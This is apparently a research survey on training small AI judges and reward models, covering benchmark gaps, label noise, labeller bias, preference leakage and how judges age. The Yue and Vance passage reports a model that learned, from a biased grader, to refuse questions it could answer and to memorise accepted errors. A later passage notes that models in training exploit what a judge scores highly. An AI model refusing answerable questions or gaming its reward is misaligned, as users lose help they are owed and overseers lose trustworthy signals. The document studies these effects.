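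The share of the gap closed also depends on which strong judge is used for comparison. On ProcessBench, FARE-20B closed 98% of the gap to GPT-5 but 75% of the gap to OpenAI's older o1-mini, which scored higher than GPT-5, at 87.9.

Xu and colleagues also ran gpt-oss at its low reasoning setting and GPT-5 at its default medium setting. The difference in settings alone could have a large effect on scores. Tan and colleagues found that o3-mini scored about ten points higher on JudgeBench at high effort than at low, about twice the improvement from FARE-20B's training. A fairer comparison is with gpt-oss-120B, a larger model from the same family that also ran at the low setting. FARE-20B closed 45% of that gap on JudgeBench, 109% on ProcessBench and 177% on When2Call. These shares are larger than those for GPT-5, but the gap still closes most on the same tasks.

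The biggest complication in measuring how much of the gap FARE-8B closes is its starting point. Xu and colleagues found the standard Qwen3-8B hard to train further, so they started from the raw version and first used examples from a 32B model to teach it to judge. This "cold-start" model was a worse judge than the standard one on most tests. The table shows the share of the gap to GPT-5 that FARE-8B closes from each starting point.

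| Test | Cold-start model | Standard Qwen3-8B | FARE-8B | Gap closed from cold start | Gap closed from standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 48.3 | 52.3 | 55.7 | 20% | 11% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 40.6 | 43.6 | 51.1 | 27% | 21% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 60.5 | 64.8 | 63.8 | 12% | −5% |
| RM-Bench | 78.1 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 7% | −5% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 72.6 | 70.9 | 78.4 | 32% | 38% |
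| ProcessBench | 38.3 | 56.7 | 63.5 | 54% | 24% |
| When2Call | 59.7 | 64.8 | 80.3 | 128% | 141% |

The cold-start column shows how much the 2.5 million samples improved the model trained on them. The last column is more useful to a developer who could download Qwen3-8B and use it as a judge. FARE-8B is much better than Qwen3-8B on tool use, moderately better at checking solutions, and slightly worse on PPE and RM-Bench.

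FARE-8B's JudgeBench score also rises from 55.7 to 60.0 when it gives a verdict without reasoning, which would close 24% of the gap from the standard model.

### Why some gaps close and others stay open

Part of FARE-8B's improvement comes from giving the same verdict more often when the order of the two answers is swapped. Averaged over the five tests that compare two answers, the standard Qwen3-8B was consistent on 74% of pairs and FARE-8B on 82%. Xu and colleagues saw consistency rise steadily during training, including in an earlier run with a different base model. If a judge becomes consistent on another 8% of pairs and is right on half of them, its consistent accuracy rises by four points, even though it is no better at telling which answer is correct. That would be enough to explain FARE-8B's entire 3.4-point gain over the standard model on JudgeBench. It also fits the results on PPE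 and RM-Bench, where each pair appears in only one order and FARE-8B did not improve, but it can't explain the 15.6-point gain on When2Call.

A likely reason for the When2Call result is that FARE's training set includes preference pairs released with that test, so the judges could learn its rules on when a chatbot should call a tool and when it should ask a question first. They seem to apply these rules without much reasoning. When FARE-20B gives only a verdict, without reasoning, its score on When2Call rises from 76.7 to 89.1. Its score on ProcessBench, where it has to work through a solution, falls from 84.4 to 73.3, about the level of the untrained model with reasoning. Training a version without the When2Call pairs would test this explanation.

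There is better experimental evidence that labels can teach a judge which qualities to value. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 86% of the comparisons of individual qualities, so they disagreed mainly about how much each quality should count. In one case, the judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans, although all 19 thought the same plan was more specific.

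Cao and colleagues then left the models unchanged and used labels only to learn a new weight for each quality. Average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full training set also narrowed the gap between small and large models. It raised Qwen3.5-4B from 63.8% to 72.9%, above the 70.8% that the 27B version scored before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the 27B model to 75.7%, so the gap between the two shrank from 7.0 points to 2.7.

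Most of the datasets in that study have preference labels. Weights can help only if the judge detects the relevant difference between the answers. When judges disagreed about which answer was better overall, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for which was more harmful. Small judges may stay behind on JudgeBench because they fail to detect the error, but the experiment did not test this.

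Tan and colleagues provide some indirect support. They had four large models answer the JudgeBench questions and then judge pairs of answers to them. Each model's two scores were within seven points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 64.6 and 64.3. If judging a hard question takes about as much ability as answering it, a label marking the winning answer won't help much. This evidence is a correlation across four models, not a training experiment.

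The relationship between judging and solving also varied by subject. GPT-4o scored higher at judging than at solving in maths (75.0 to 58.9), but lower in coding (59.5 to 73.8). Mistakes in a written maths solution may be easier to spot than mistakes in code, which would help explain why FARE-20B did so well on ProcessBench and was better at choosing between maths answers than between code answers. But FARE's training set has many samples of step-by-step maths checking and draws on questions from the same competition maths collection, so familiarity may be part of the reason here too.

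Different subjects can also interfere with each other during training. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RM-OPD* by adding training in maths, then code, then safety to a 7B judge.

| RewardBench accuracy | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Maths added | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Code added | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Safety added | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

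Maths training lowered the safety score, and the later additions reduced the ten-point gain in maths by almost four points. Despite this interference, all three scores ended well above where they started. Su and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each subject and then had one judge learn from all three. That judge's average score over eight tests was about 5% higher than that of a judge trained directly on the mixture.

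These explanations fit the earlier results. The self-taught 70B judge improved mostly in chat and safety. In *WorldPM*, small models learned to spot planted flaws but barely improved on objective knowledge.

### Putting reward models and generative judges on the same scale

JudgeBench scores are not directly comparable between reward models and generative judges, because only a generative judge can lose points by contradicting itself. Adjusting for chance helps, but a more direct method is to convert the generative judge's score into ordinary accuracy. On pairs where its verdict changes with the order, it is right exactly once out of two, so

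ordinary accuracy = consistent accuracy + ½ × (share of pairs where the verdict changes)

The 8B *J1* judge scored 42.0 and changed its verdict on 28% of pairs, so its ordinary accuracy was about 56%. The 70B version scored 60.0 and changed its verdict on 21% of pairs, which gives an ordinary accuracy of 70.5%.

FARE-20B scored 64.3 on JudgeBench. Across five tests, it changes its verdict on an average of about 17% of pairs. If that rate holds on JudgeBench, its ordinary accuracy there is roughly 73%, about the same as the 1.7B Skywork-Reward-V2 model's 72.9. The published scores make the Skywork reward model look more than eight points better.

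The figure that matters depends on how developers use the judge. Ordinary accuracy suits a judge that reads each pair once. Judging each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts takes twice as many judge calls, but lets developers identify unreliable verdicts.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring both kinds of judge so that guessing earns 50% on JudgeBench. An 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 76.4%, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, without judge training, scored 61.1% and 61.5%. The small reward model therefore still beats a general model four times its size when guessing earns both the same score. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) points out a similar problem with RM-Bench, where judges that compare answers side by side do a different task from reward models.

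### Why parity on RewardBench proves little

Many claims that a small judge matches a large one rely on RewardBench scores. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and newer tests while developing Skywork-Reward-V2. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the newer tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same.

For example, Skywork's earlier 8B model scored 93.1 on RewardBench, while an older 8B model called OffsetBias scored 89.0. But OffsetBias led by 71.3 to 64.7 on RM-Bench, and was slightly ahead on JudgeBench and PPE's checkable answers. The Skywork model also did better on RewardBench 2, so its RewardBench lead did mean something, but it did not show which judge was better at catching errors.

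One reason is that the top scores on RewardBench are already near the maximum. Tan and colleagues report that the best models reach 97% on its reasoning sections, and suspect that training data overlaps with the test. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that RewardBench's design favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, which is a particular problem for synthetic data. Liu and colleagues also found that 16 of the top 20 models used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

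The size of the gap depends on the test. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 general models as judges in March and April 2026. The table shows how often two of those models agreed with the labels.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 81.0 | 84.8 | 3.8 |
| RewardBench | 82.9 | 94.3 | 11.4 |
| JudgeBench | 64.5 | 95.6 | 31.1 |

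An 8B judge that gained four points on every test would match Claude on MT-Bench, but would close only about a third of the gap on RewardBench and 13% of it on JudgeBench. Rankings also differ between tests. After a correction for chance agreement, Llama-3.3-70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th of 21 on JudgeBench.

### Where the gap stands in 2026

The best general models now score far above GPT-4o on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%, with any built-in reasoning switched off. Those figures may be slightly too high, since the models' chance-corrected scores correspond to about 92% and 94%, respectively, on an evenly balanced choice between two answers. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in the same study, so small judges have a much higher score to match than they did two years ago.

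These are ordinary accuracies, so reward models are a reasonable comparison. The Skywork-Reward-V2 judge built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.0, about 16 points below Claude. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 73.4, while Qwen3-8B itself scored 64.5 in tests by Norman and colleagues. Training therefore closed roughly 30% of the gap to Claude. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different prompts and averaged the subjects differently.

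On RewardBench 2, small trained judges do much better against large open models. The Skywork judge built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1, while *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a score of 76.1 for Qwen3-235B, a general model almost 30 times the judge's size.

But using a newer base model can help as much as judge training. The Apertus developers wanted a cheaper replacement for Qwen3-235B, which needed four server nodes. Without judge training, Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model that fits on one node, scored 84.0 on JudgeBench, compared with the larger model's 77.5, and matched it on RewardBench 2 with 76.5. Within RewardBench 2, the 27B model was six points worse at spotting answers that stray from the question and 11 points better at treating several correct answers as equally good. Another recent model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, beat the 235B model on JudgeBench but scored only 65.5 on RewardBench 2.

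A judge's accuracy can also stop improving as training continues. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a judge built on Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Its scores kept moving closer to the labelled ones during training, but it stopped getting better at picking the better answer.

The gap is also wide on less familiar tasks. *RankJudge* (2026) tests general models on multi-turn conversations and rates the models on a chess-style scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first with 1,959 points, and gpt-oss-20B, the model FARE-20B started from, ranked last with 762.

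Judge training does not always help with such tasks. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests judges on mathematical proofs written in computer-checkable code, with five kinds of planted error. RISE-Judge-7B, the smaller of the judges that Yu and colleagues trained on difficult pairs, scored between 2% and 20% depending on the kind of error, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 52% and 78%. Another trained 7B judge, Con-J, beat Claude on two of the five kinds, scoring 94% on proofs that contained Python code. On wrong proofs defended by a plausible explanation in English, Con-J scored 20% and Claude scored 68%.

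## Whether a judge can become better than its labeller

Some judges trained on a stronger model's verdicts have outperformed that model. The 33B *JudgeLM* judge, for example, agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did, even though GPT-4 wrote all of the judge's training labels. Whether this can happen depends largely on the kind of mistakes the labeller makes. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many labels, but the judge learns consistent mistakes because it can't distinguish them from part of the task.

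### How random errors average out

Suppose answers that cite a source are slightly better than answers that don't, and would win 60% of comparisons if every label were correct. They would win 20 percentage points more often than they lose, and this lead is what a judge has to detect. Now suppose the labeller flips each label with probability e, independently of everything else. Each flip turns a win into a loss or a loss into a win, so the lead becomes

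(1 − e) × 20 − e × 20 = (1 − 2e) × 20

The lead is 16 points with 10% errors and 8 points with 30%. It stays positive as long as the error rate e is below 50%, so enough labels will always reveal it.

Chance fluctuations in the average of n labels shrink in proportion to 1/√n. If the lead shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2e), the fluctuations have to shrink by the same factor to keep it equally visible. The number of labels must therefore grow by a factor of

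1 / (1 − 2e)²

A 10% error rate means about 1.6 times as many labels are needed as with no errors (1/0.8²), and a 30% error rate means 6.25 times as many (1/0.4²). The labeller with the 30% error rate therefore has to supply four times as many labels as the one with the 10% rate, so it is worth using only if it costs less than a quarter as much per pair. That cost has to include writing the answers, because more labels usually require more pairs.

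The rule is approximate and works best when each label is weak evidence, as in this example. If citing a source always made an answer better, the noisier labeller would need about nine times as many labels as the other, not four.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly flipped labels in a set of 160,800 human-labelled pairs and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on them. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. With 30% flipped, the smaller model still scored above 61%, and it fell to chance only at 50%. By the rule, 30% errors make 160,800 pairs worth about 26,000, which is still a lot of data. These results are consistent with the rule, but they don't test it because Wu did not vary the size of the training set.

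However, random errors also raised the correlation between an answer's score and its length, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. A model seems to rely more on simple cues, such as length, when it gets a weaker signal about quality.

The rule also assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Labellers presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs like these, so a labeller's error rate may understate the damage its errors do.

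If developers know the error rate, e, they can adjust the training formula to correct for it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) uses a version of DPO that multiplies the penalty for each label by (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) and subtracts e/(1 − 2e) times the penalty for the opposite label. At 30% errors, these weights are 1.75 and 0.75. The effects of the wrong labels then cancel out on average, but the larger weights magnify chance fluctuations, so the correction doesn't remove the need for more data.

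### Why systematic errors do not average out

Imagine two labellers that each get 70% of pairs right. One makes random mistakes and the other favours longer answers. The longer answer is better in half of the pairs and worse in the rest.

| Labeller | Correct labels when the longer answer is better | Correct labels when the shorter answer is better | Labeller's accuracy | Judge's accuracy with unlimited labels |
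|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 70% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Prefers length | 95% | 45% | 70% | 50% |

With unlimited labels, the judge learns which answer usually wins in each kind of pair. A judge trained on the first labeller's labels learns to pick the better answer every time, which makes it 30 points more accurate than the labeller. The second labeller picks the longer answer 55% of the time even when that answer is worse, so a judge trained on its labels learns to pick the longer answer every time and is 20 points less accurate than the labeller.

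More labels make the judge more likely to learn the labeller's mistake. With 100 labels for pairs where the shorter answer is better, there is about a 15% chance that most of them favour the shorter answer by luck and the judge correctly learns to prefer it. With 10,000 labels, that chance is practically zero. A real judge weighs many features at once and would not be so absolute, but extra labels still teach it the labeller's preference more exactly.

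Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, express this as a formula. Training changes a model in small steps, and the labels determine the direction of each step. If all the labels come from a teacher model, the expected squared error in that direction is

B² + σ²/N

where N is the number of labels used for the step, σ² measures how much the directions from individual labels vary, and B is the teacher's systematic bias. Increasing N shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

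They also tested this with real teachers on the 80,000 pairs from *Skywork-Reward*, treating the dataset's own labels as correct. They kept those labels for 5% of the training pairs and had a teacher label the rest. The student was a 3B Llama model, and they trained only its final scoring layer.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, labels pooled | Student, bias corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
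| Llama-3.2-1B | 82 | 71 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74 | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-2-large | 66 | 64 | 73 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50 | 55 | 71 |

When the researchers pooled the labels without correction, the student performed worse than each of the three trained teachers. Their correction was to compare the teacher's labels with the trusted ones on the same 5% of pairs and use the difference to offset part of the bias. With this correction, the student outperformed the Qwen and GPT-2 teachers.

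Some of that gain may not come from the teachers. A student trained on the trusted 5% alone scored 66, but the corrected student scored 71 even when the "teacher" was guessing. Guesses carry no information about the right label, so the five extra points probably came partly from the training procedure or chance.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how differently the two kinds of error spread, although its models were trained to answer questions, not to judge. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. They either answered a short factual question or said "I don't know", and a grader decided the reward. One grader accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary code computed from the text. The model memorised the accepted errors on its training questions, but on new questions the grader accepted its wrong answers no more often than chance.

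A consistent error spread much further. Among 750 training questions, one small judge at a strict setting rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that named the capital of a former state, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. The Llama model trained with this judge then refused to answer 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly. With a more lenient grader, changing only those 12 verdicts from acceptances to rejections raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

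The trained model turned a tendency into almost a rule, much like the judge that always picks the longer answer. With a majority vote of five judges, the two trained models still refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they knew, because the judges shared the same uncertainty.

### Judges that favour their teacher's answers

Many models prefer answers they wrote themselves, and a judge can inherit that preference from its teacher. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B on GPT-4's verdicts and reasoning for up to 3,400 pairs. They trained other copies on verdicts from GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B for the same pairs. The first column of results below comes from a test in which GPT-4 deliberately wrote the worse answer, for example by adding factual errors, and another model wrote the better one.

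| Judge | Flawed GPT-4 answers | RewardBench sample | MT-Bench sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before training | 32.2 | 83.5 | 57.1 |
| Trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts | 26.9 | 93.1 | 69.5 |
| Trained on Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts | 36.0 | 91.5 | 71.5 |
| Trained on GPT-4's verdicts | 18.2 | 96.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 data corrected with GPT-3.5 | 39.1 | 94.7 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4 data corrected with Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 94.5 | 71.6 |

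The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts was the best on RewardBench but the worst at rejecting flawed GPT-4 answers. Some of this bias towards GPT-4's answers came from the written reasoning. When the researchers kept only the pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict, the judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning scored 18.0 and the one trained on GPT-3.5's scored 23.0.

The proposed correction, called AGDe-Judge, uses a second model as an assistant:

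1. The assistant labels the same pairs as GPT-4. The researchers train a separate model on the pairs where the two agree and use it to remove pairs whose labels look doubtful.
2. The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's reasoning to take them into account.
3. The judge learns from the remaining labels and the rewritten reasoning.

Filtering the labels alone raised the score from 18.2 to 27.4. Rewriting the reasoning alone raised it to 33.5, and doing both raised it to 39.1.

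Even the corrected judge chose the flawed answer more than half the time. The Mistral model also did so about two thirds of the time before it was trained on any of GPT-4's verdicts, so that training can't fully explain the preference. Flawed GPT-4 answers are well written, and weak judges often miss errors in polished text. The result also depended heavily on how strictly the researchers filtered the labels, with scores of 27.7 at a looser setting and 23.9 at a stricter one.

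Changing the teacher may be a simpler remedy. The judge trained on Qwen's verdicts scored 36.0 without any correction, although it did worse than the corrected judges on RewardBench. Liu, Li and colleagues tested the correction only on GPT-4's data, so it is unclear how well it would work with other teachers.

### When the judge and the evaluated model share a source

A similar bias appears when the evaluated model has learned from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of a small chatbot on each set of answers. The three large models then served as judges, comparing the resulting chatbots with each other.

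The leakage score measures how much a judge favours its own student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that same student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 20% above it. The leakage score for the two judges is the average of this 20% and the equivalent figure for Gemini's student.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, about what win rates of 62% and 38% would produce. It was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but almost zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias does not affect every pair. When the judges were models closely related to GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell to 8.9%. With older, more distantly related models, it was 2.8%.

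Much of the leakage seems to come from style. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their stylistic patterns cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths. It was also much lower, at 5.2%, when the chatbots learned from a teacher's preference labels through DPO instead of imitating its answers.

Shared preferences can therefore make a small judge look more accurate than it is. If GPT-4o labels a judge's training data, the judge may favour chatbots that learned from GPT-4o, and a test also labelled by GPT-4o would give it a higher score for doing so. Li, Sun and colleagues tested large general models, not trained judges, but the Mistral results suggest that small judges do pick up such preferences. JudgeBench largely avoids the problem because its labels can be checked.

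### Labels that need no verdict

All these biases come from a model's opinion about which answer is better. Some labels don't depend on that opinion, because the worse answer can be identified by checking against a known solution, inserting an error into one answer, or writing one answer to an altered instruction. Such a label can be right even when the model that wrote the answers could not have judged them, since it is easier to insert an error into a correct solution than to find an error in a flawed one. This is how the judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* could score higher than GPT-4 on RewardBench without a stronger labeller.

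Checking answers against known solutions gives the most realistic pairs, and an answer with a wrong final result almost always contains a real fault. The answer labelled as better is less reliable, because it may have reached the right result by luck. Suppose a model cannot solve a multiple-choice question with four options and guesses 20 times. It will be right about five times, and pairing five right answers with 15 wrong ones gives 75 preference pairs in which neither side contains sound reasoning. The labels are correct about the result, but a judge that imitates reasoning learns little from them.

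Inserting an error into an answer makes the preference label nearly certain if the original answer was correct and the change makes it worse. However, an otherwise excellent answer with one wrong detail is unusual, so learning to spot inserted errors may not help a judge much with natural ones, as the results for small models in *WorldPM* suggest.

A judge can still learn something about human preferences from pairs of this kind. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes a half-billion-parameter reward model trained on small revisions Claude Sonnet 4 made to tutors' replies. It agreed with human preferences 69% of the time, and 74% after the researchers added existing data. It also beat larger reward models, though only on this narrow task. The researchers warn that revisions by a single model may carry that model's style and may not reflect real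 conversations between students and tutors.

Labels are least certain for answers deliberately written to be worse. If a program changes "write a poem about the sea" to "write a poem about the ocean", a poem written for the second request may answer the first just as well. When the change is large, the label is reliable, but the pair is often too easy.

In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a check that could catch labels of this kind. They start from a criterion, such as citing primary sources, and collect 20 answers to each of several prompts. One judge scores how well each answer meets the criterion, and another scores its overall quality without knowing the criterion. They discard a prompt if answers that meet the criterion are not clearly better overall, as might happen with a request for a poem.

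They then check individual pairs with the ratio

gap in criterion score ÷ the larger of the two gaps

If the two answers differ by 2 points on the criterion and 5 points in overall quality, the ratio is 0.4, below their cutoff of 0.6. They drop the pair because something other than the criterion explains most of the difference. An 8B chatbot trained on 20,000 of the surviving pairs scored 68.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, while a chatbot trained on 35,000 human-labelled pairs scored 66.5. But both judges were DeepSeek-V3.2 with different prompts, so the check brings back a model's opinion and the biases that constructed labels were supposed to avoid.

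### Questions with no solution to check

Altering an instruction can produce a post about the wrong island, but none of these methods can determine which of two good travel posts about Hawaii is more engaging. People's preferences are the standard for such questions of taste, so a judge can improve on a model labeller only by matching those preferences more closely, which requires at least some human labels.

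Developers can get more from a small number of trusted labels by using them to train or correct a cheaper labeller. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 trusted labels to train a small classifier, which then labelled further pairs. For training chatbots with DPO, this worked as well as using 1,000 to 2,500 trusted labels directly.

Afzali and colleagues trained labellers with at most half a billion parameters on 30% of a human-labelled dataset and had them label the rest. They weighted each label by 2p − 1, where p is the labeller's confidence in its choice, so a label with 95% confidence counts nine times as much as one with 55%. They then trained chatbots larger than the labellers on these weighted labels. A separate reward model scored these chatbots higher than chatbots trained on human labels for the same pairs.

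One possible explanation is that the labeller learned what people typically prefer, which removed some of the random disagreement between individuals. The evidence is limited because each result comes from a single training run and the grader was a model. Confidence weighting would make the judge worse if the labeller were confident in biased labels, such as those that favour longer responses.

### Better labels or more labels

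A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a few labels from a strong labeller and many from a weak one. The ideal experiment would have several labellers judge the same pairs, train a judge on as many of each labeller's labels as the same budget buys, and test those judges on questions with known answers. No such experiment has turned up among work from 2025 and 2026, although several studies cover part of the question.

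Liu, Li and colleagues changed the teacher but kept the original pairs, and the stronger teacher improved some scores and worsened others. Yue and Vance also varied the grader's strength, with a fixed number of training questions. Graders that knew the answers corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than a grader that knew none. Their main advantage was that they did not teach the model to avoid a whole category.

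Banerjee and colleagues matched costs when training chatbots, but all their synthetic labels came from one model, Qwen3-32B. They had Qwen label each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and used the majority label. On average, 92% of the labels for each helpfulness pair agreed with the majority, so random error probably doesn't explain why their gains levelled off early.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, come closer to testing this for judges, but they changed the labeller and the number of labels together. They trained a half-billion-parameter reward model on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, or on both. Training on the human labels alone gave the best result.

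If the human and Gemini labels differed only in random error, Gemini's larger number of labels should have made up for a moderate gap in accuracy. By the rule above, if 20% of the human labels were wrong, Gemini's would still have been more useful with any error rate below about 31%. Gemini's labels may have been noisier than that, but a systematic difference from human taste seems more likely.

The effect of weighting the data supports this explanation. Driss and colleagues calculated how giving each training example more or less weight would change the reward model's errors on a small trusted set, and adjusted the weights accordingly. With these weights, training on Gemini's labels worked almost as well as training on human labels, and training on both worked better than either alone. Banerjee and colleagues mixed human and synthetic pairs without such weights, and on average no mixture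 clearly beat the better of the two sources.

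## Whether trained judges keep up with new models and new questions

A small judge can match a large one on a fixed test and still fall behind in use. Users ask new questions, and newer models write better answers, with mistakes that may be unlike any in the judge's training data. A newer model also replaces the large judge that the small one had matched. Keeping up is hardest when the judge supplies rewards for training, because the model in training adapts its answers to whatever the judge scores highly.

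### How Singh and colleagues measured ageing

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested separately how judges handle new answers and new questions. They used about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems from DeepScaleR and exam questions from MMLU-Pro, all with known solutions. Nine models wrote 20 answers to each question. On the maths problems, four weak models, such as Gemma-2-9B, were right 17 to 26% of the time, and five strong ones, such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, 42 to 50%. The strong models are mostly newer, so they stand in for the next generation.

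Each preference pair contained a correct answer and a wrong one from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising the better model's style. GPT-4o wrote the verdicts and reasoning used to train the judges. The researchers trained judges from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B with three recipes: imitation of GPT-4o's correct verdicts, DPO on correct and incorrect verdicts, and the two combined. Each recipe produced an "old" judge, trained on the weak models' answers, and a "refreshed" judge, trained on the same number of samples from the strong models. The training sets held 70,000 samples for maths and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro.

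Each of the study's five measures is the difference between two consistent accuracies, in percentage points. The MMLU-Pro results cover only the Ministral and Mistral judges.

| Measure | Definition | Maths, range | Maths, average | MMLU-Pro, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | Old judge on strong models' answers − old judge on weak models' answers | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
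| RefreshAdvantage | Refreshed judge − old judge, both on strong models' answers | 0.3 to 7.6 | 4.1 | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | Refreshed judge − old judge, both on weak models' answers | −3.3 to 2.1 | −1.1 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| CompatibilityShift | Refreshed judge on weak models' answers − refreshed judge on strong models' answers | −3.4 to 1.9 | −1.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| QuestionGen | Accuracy on unseen questions − accuracy on questions from training, with new answers to both | −10.2 to 0.6 | −4.9 | −4.5 to −1.1 |

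### Answers from newer models

Every old judge was less accurate on the strong models' answers. Singh and colleagues take this as a failure to generalise, but the base models also scored lower on these answers before any judge training. In maths, their scores fell by 3.5 points on average, almost the same as the trained judges' 3.6. So FutureProof seems to measure mostly how much harder strong models' answers are to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are subtler.

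RefreshAdvantage is a better measure of how much outdated training data hurts a judge, because it compares both judges on the same test. In maths, refreshing the data added 4.1 points on average without adding any samples. Tripling the data in *JudgeLM* added two to three points to the 7B judge, but on a different kind of test. Refreshing added 4.0 to 7.6 points with the recipes that used DPO and 0.3 to 2.0 points with imitation alone.

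Training on old data from weak models still gave most of the benefit of training on strong models' answers. The Mistral-24B judge scored 38.0 on strong models' maths answers before training. Training it with both methods raised the score to 65.2 using weak models' answers and 71.1 using strong models' answers, so the old data gave 82% of the improvement. For eight of the nine maths judges, this share was between 76% and 98%. The exception was the Llama judge trained with DPO alone, at 47%.

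A refreshed judge can also replace the old one with little loss, since it was about a point worse on the weak models' answers in maths and usually slightly better on MMLU-Pro.

Developers might prefer to update an existing judge instead of retraining it from scratch. Singh and colleagues tested this by giving the old DPO judges one pass through the strong models' answers, compared with three passes for the refreshed judges. The table shows consistent accuracy on strong models' answers to unseen maths problems.

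| Base model | Before training | Old judge | Old judge, updated | Refreshed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 38.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

The updated judges remained about four points behind the refreshed ones, and only the Llama judge clearly improved. These scores don't support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that updating largely removes the advantage of retraining from scratch. In a second setting, which let the judges move further from their starting point, the Llama judge scored 38.4, but the other two scored worse than before the update. More passes through the new data might have helped.

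The experiment covers only one step between model generations, and even its strong models solved no more than half of the maths problems. A judge used for several years would face a larger change.

### Questions the judge has not seen

The judges' accuracy fell slightly more on new questions than on new answers. The most accurate judge, built on Mistral-24B, scored 81.3 on new answers to maths problems from its training set and 71.1 on problems it had not seen. The untrained models scored about the same on both sets, so the unseen problems were not harder. The trained judges had probably learned something about the individual problems, perhaps their solutions. That would also explain why the largest judge usually lost the most accuracy, since larger models memorise more easily.

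This test is easier than real use because the unseen problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Huang and colleagues found much larger drops in performance when trained judges were given a different kind of task.

These results suggest that developers scaling up synthetic data would gain more from varied pairs than from a larger number of similar ones. More pairs from the same models on the same questions may mostly teach the judge to handle those questions, while adding new questions, and answers from current models, prepares it for what it will have to judge.

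### Regenerating the data

Developers can replace synthetic data faster than human labels. When a new model comes out, they can grade its answers against known solutions to make new preference pairs without waiting for annotators. Apart from the cost of retraining, little prevents them from doing this for every major release.

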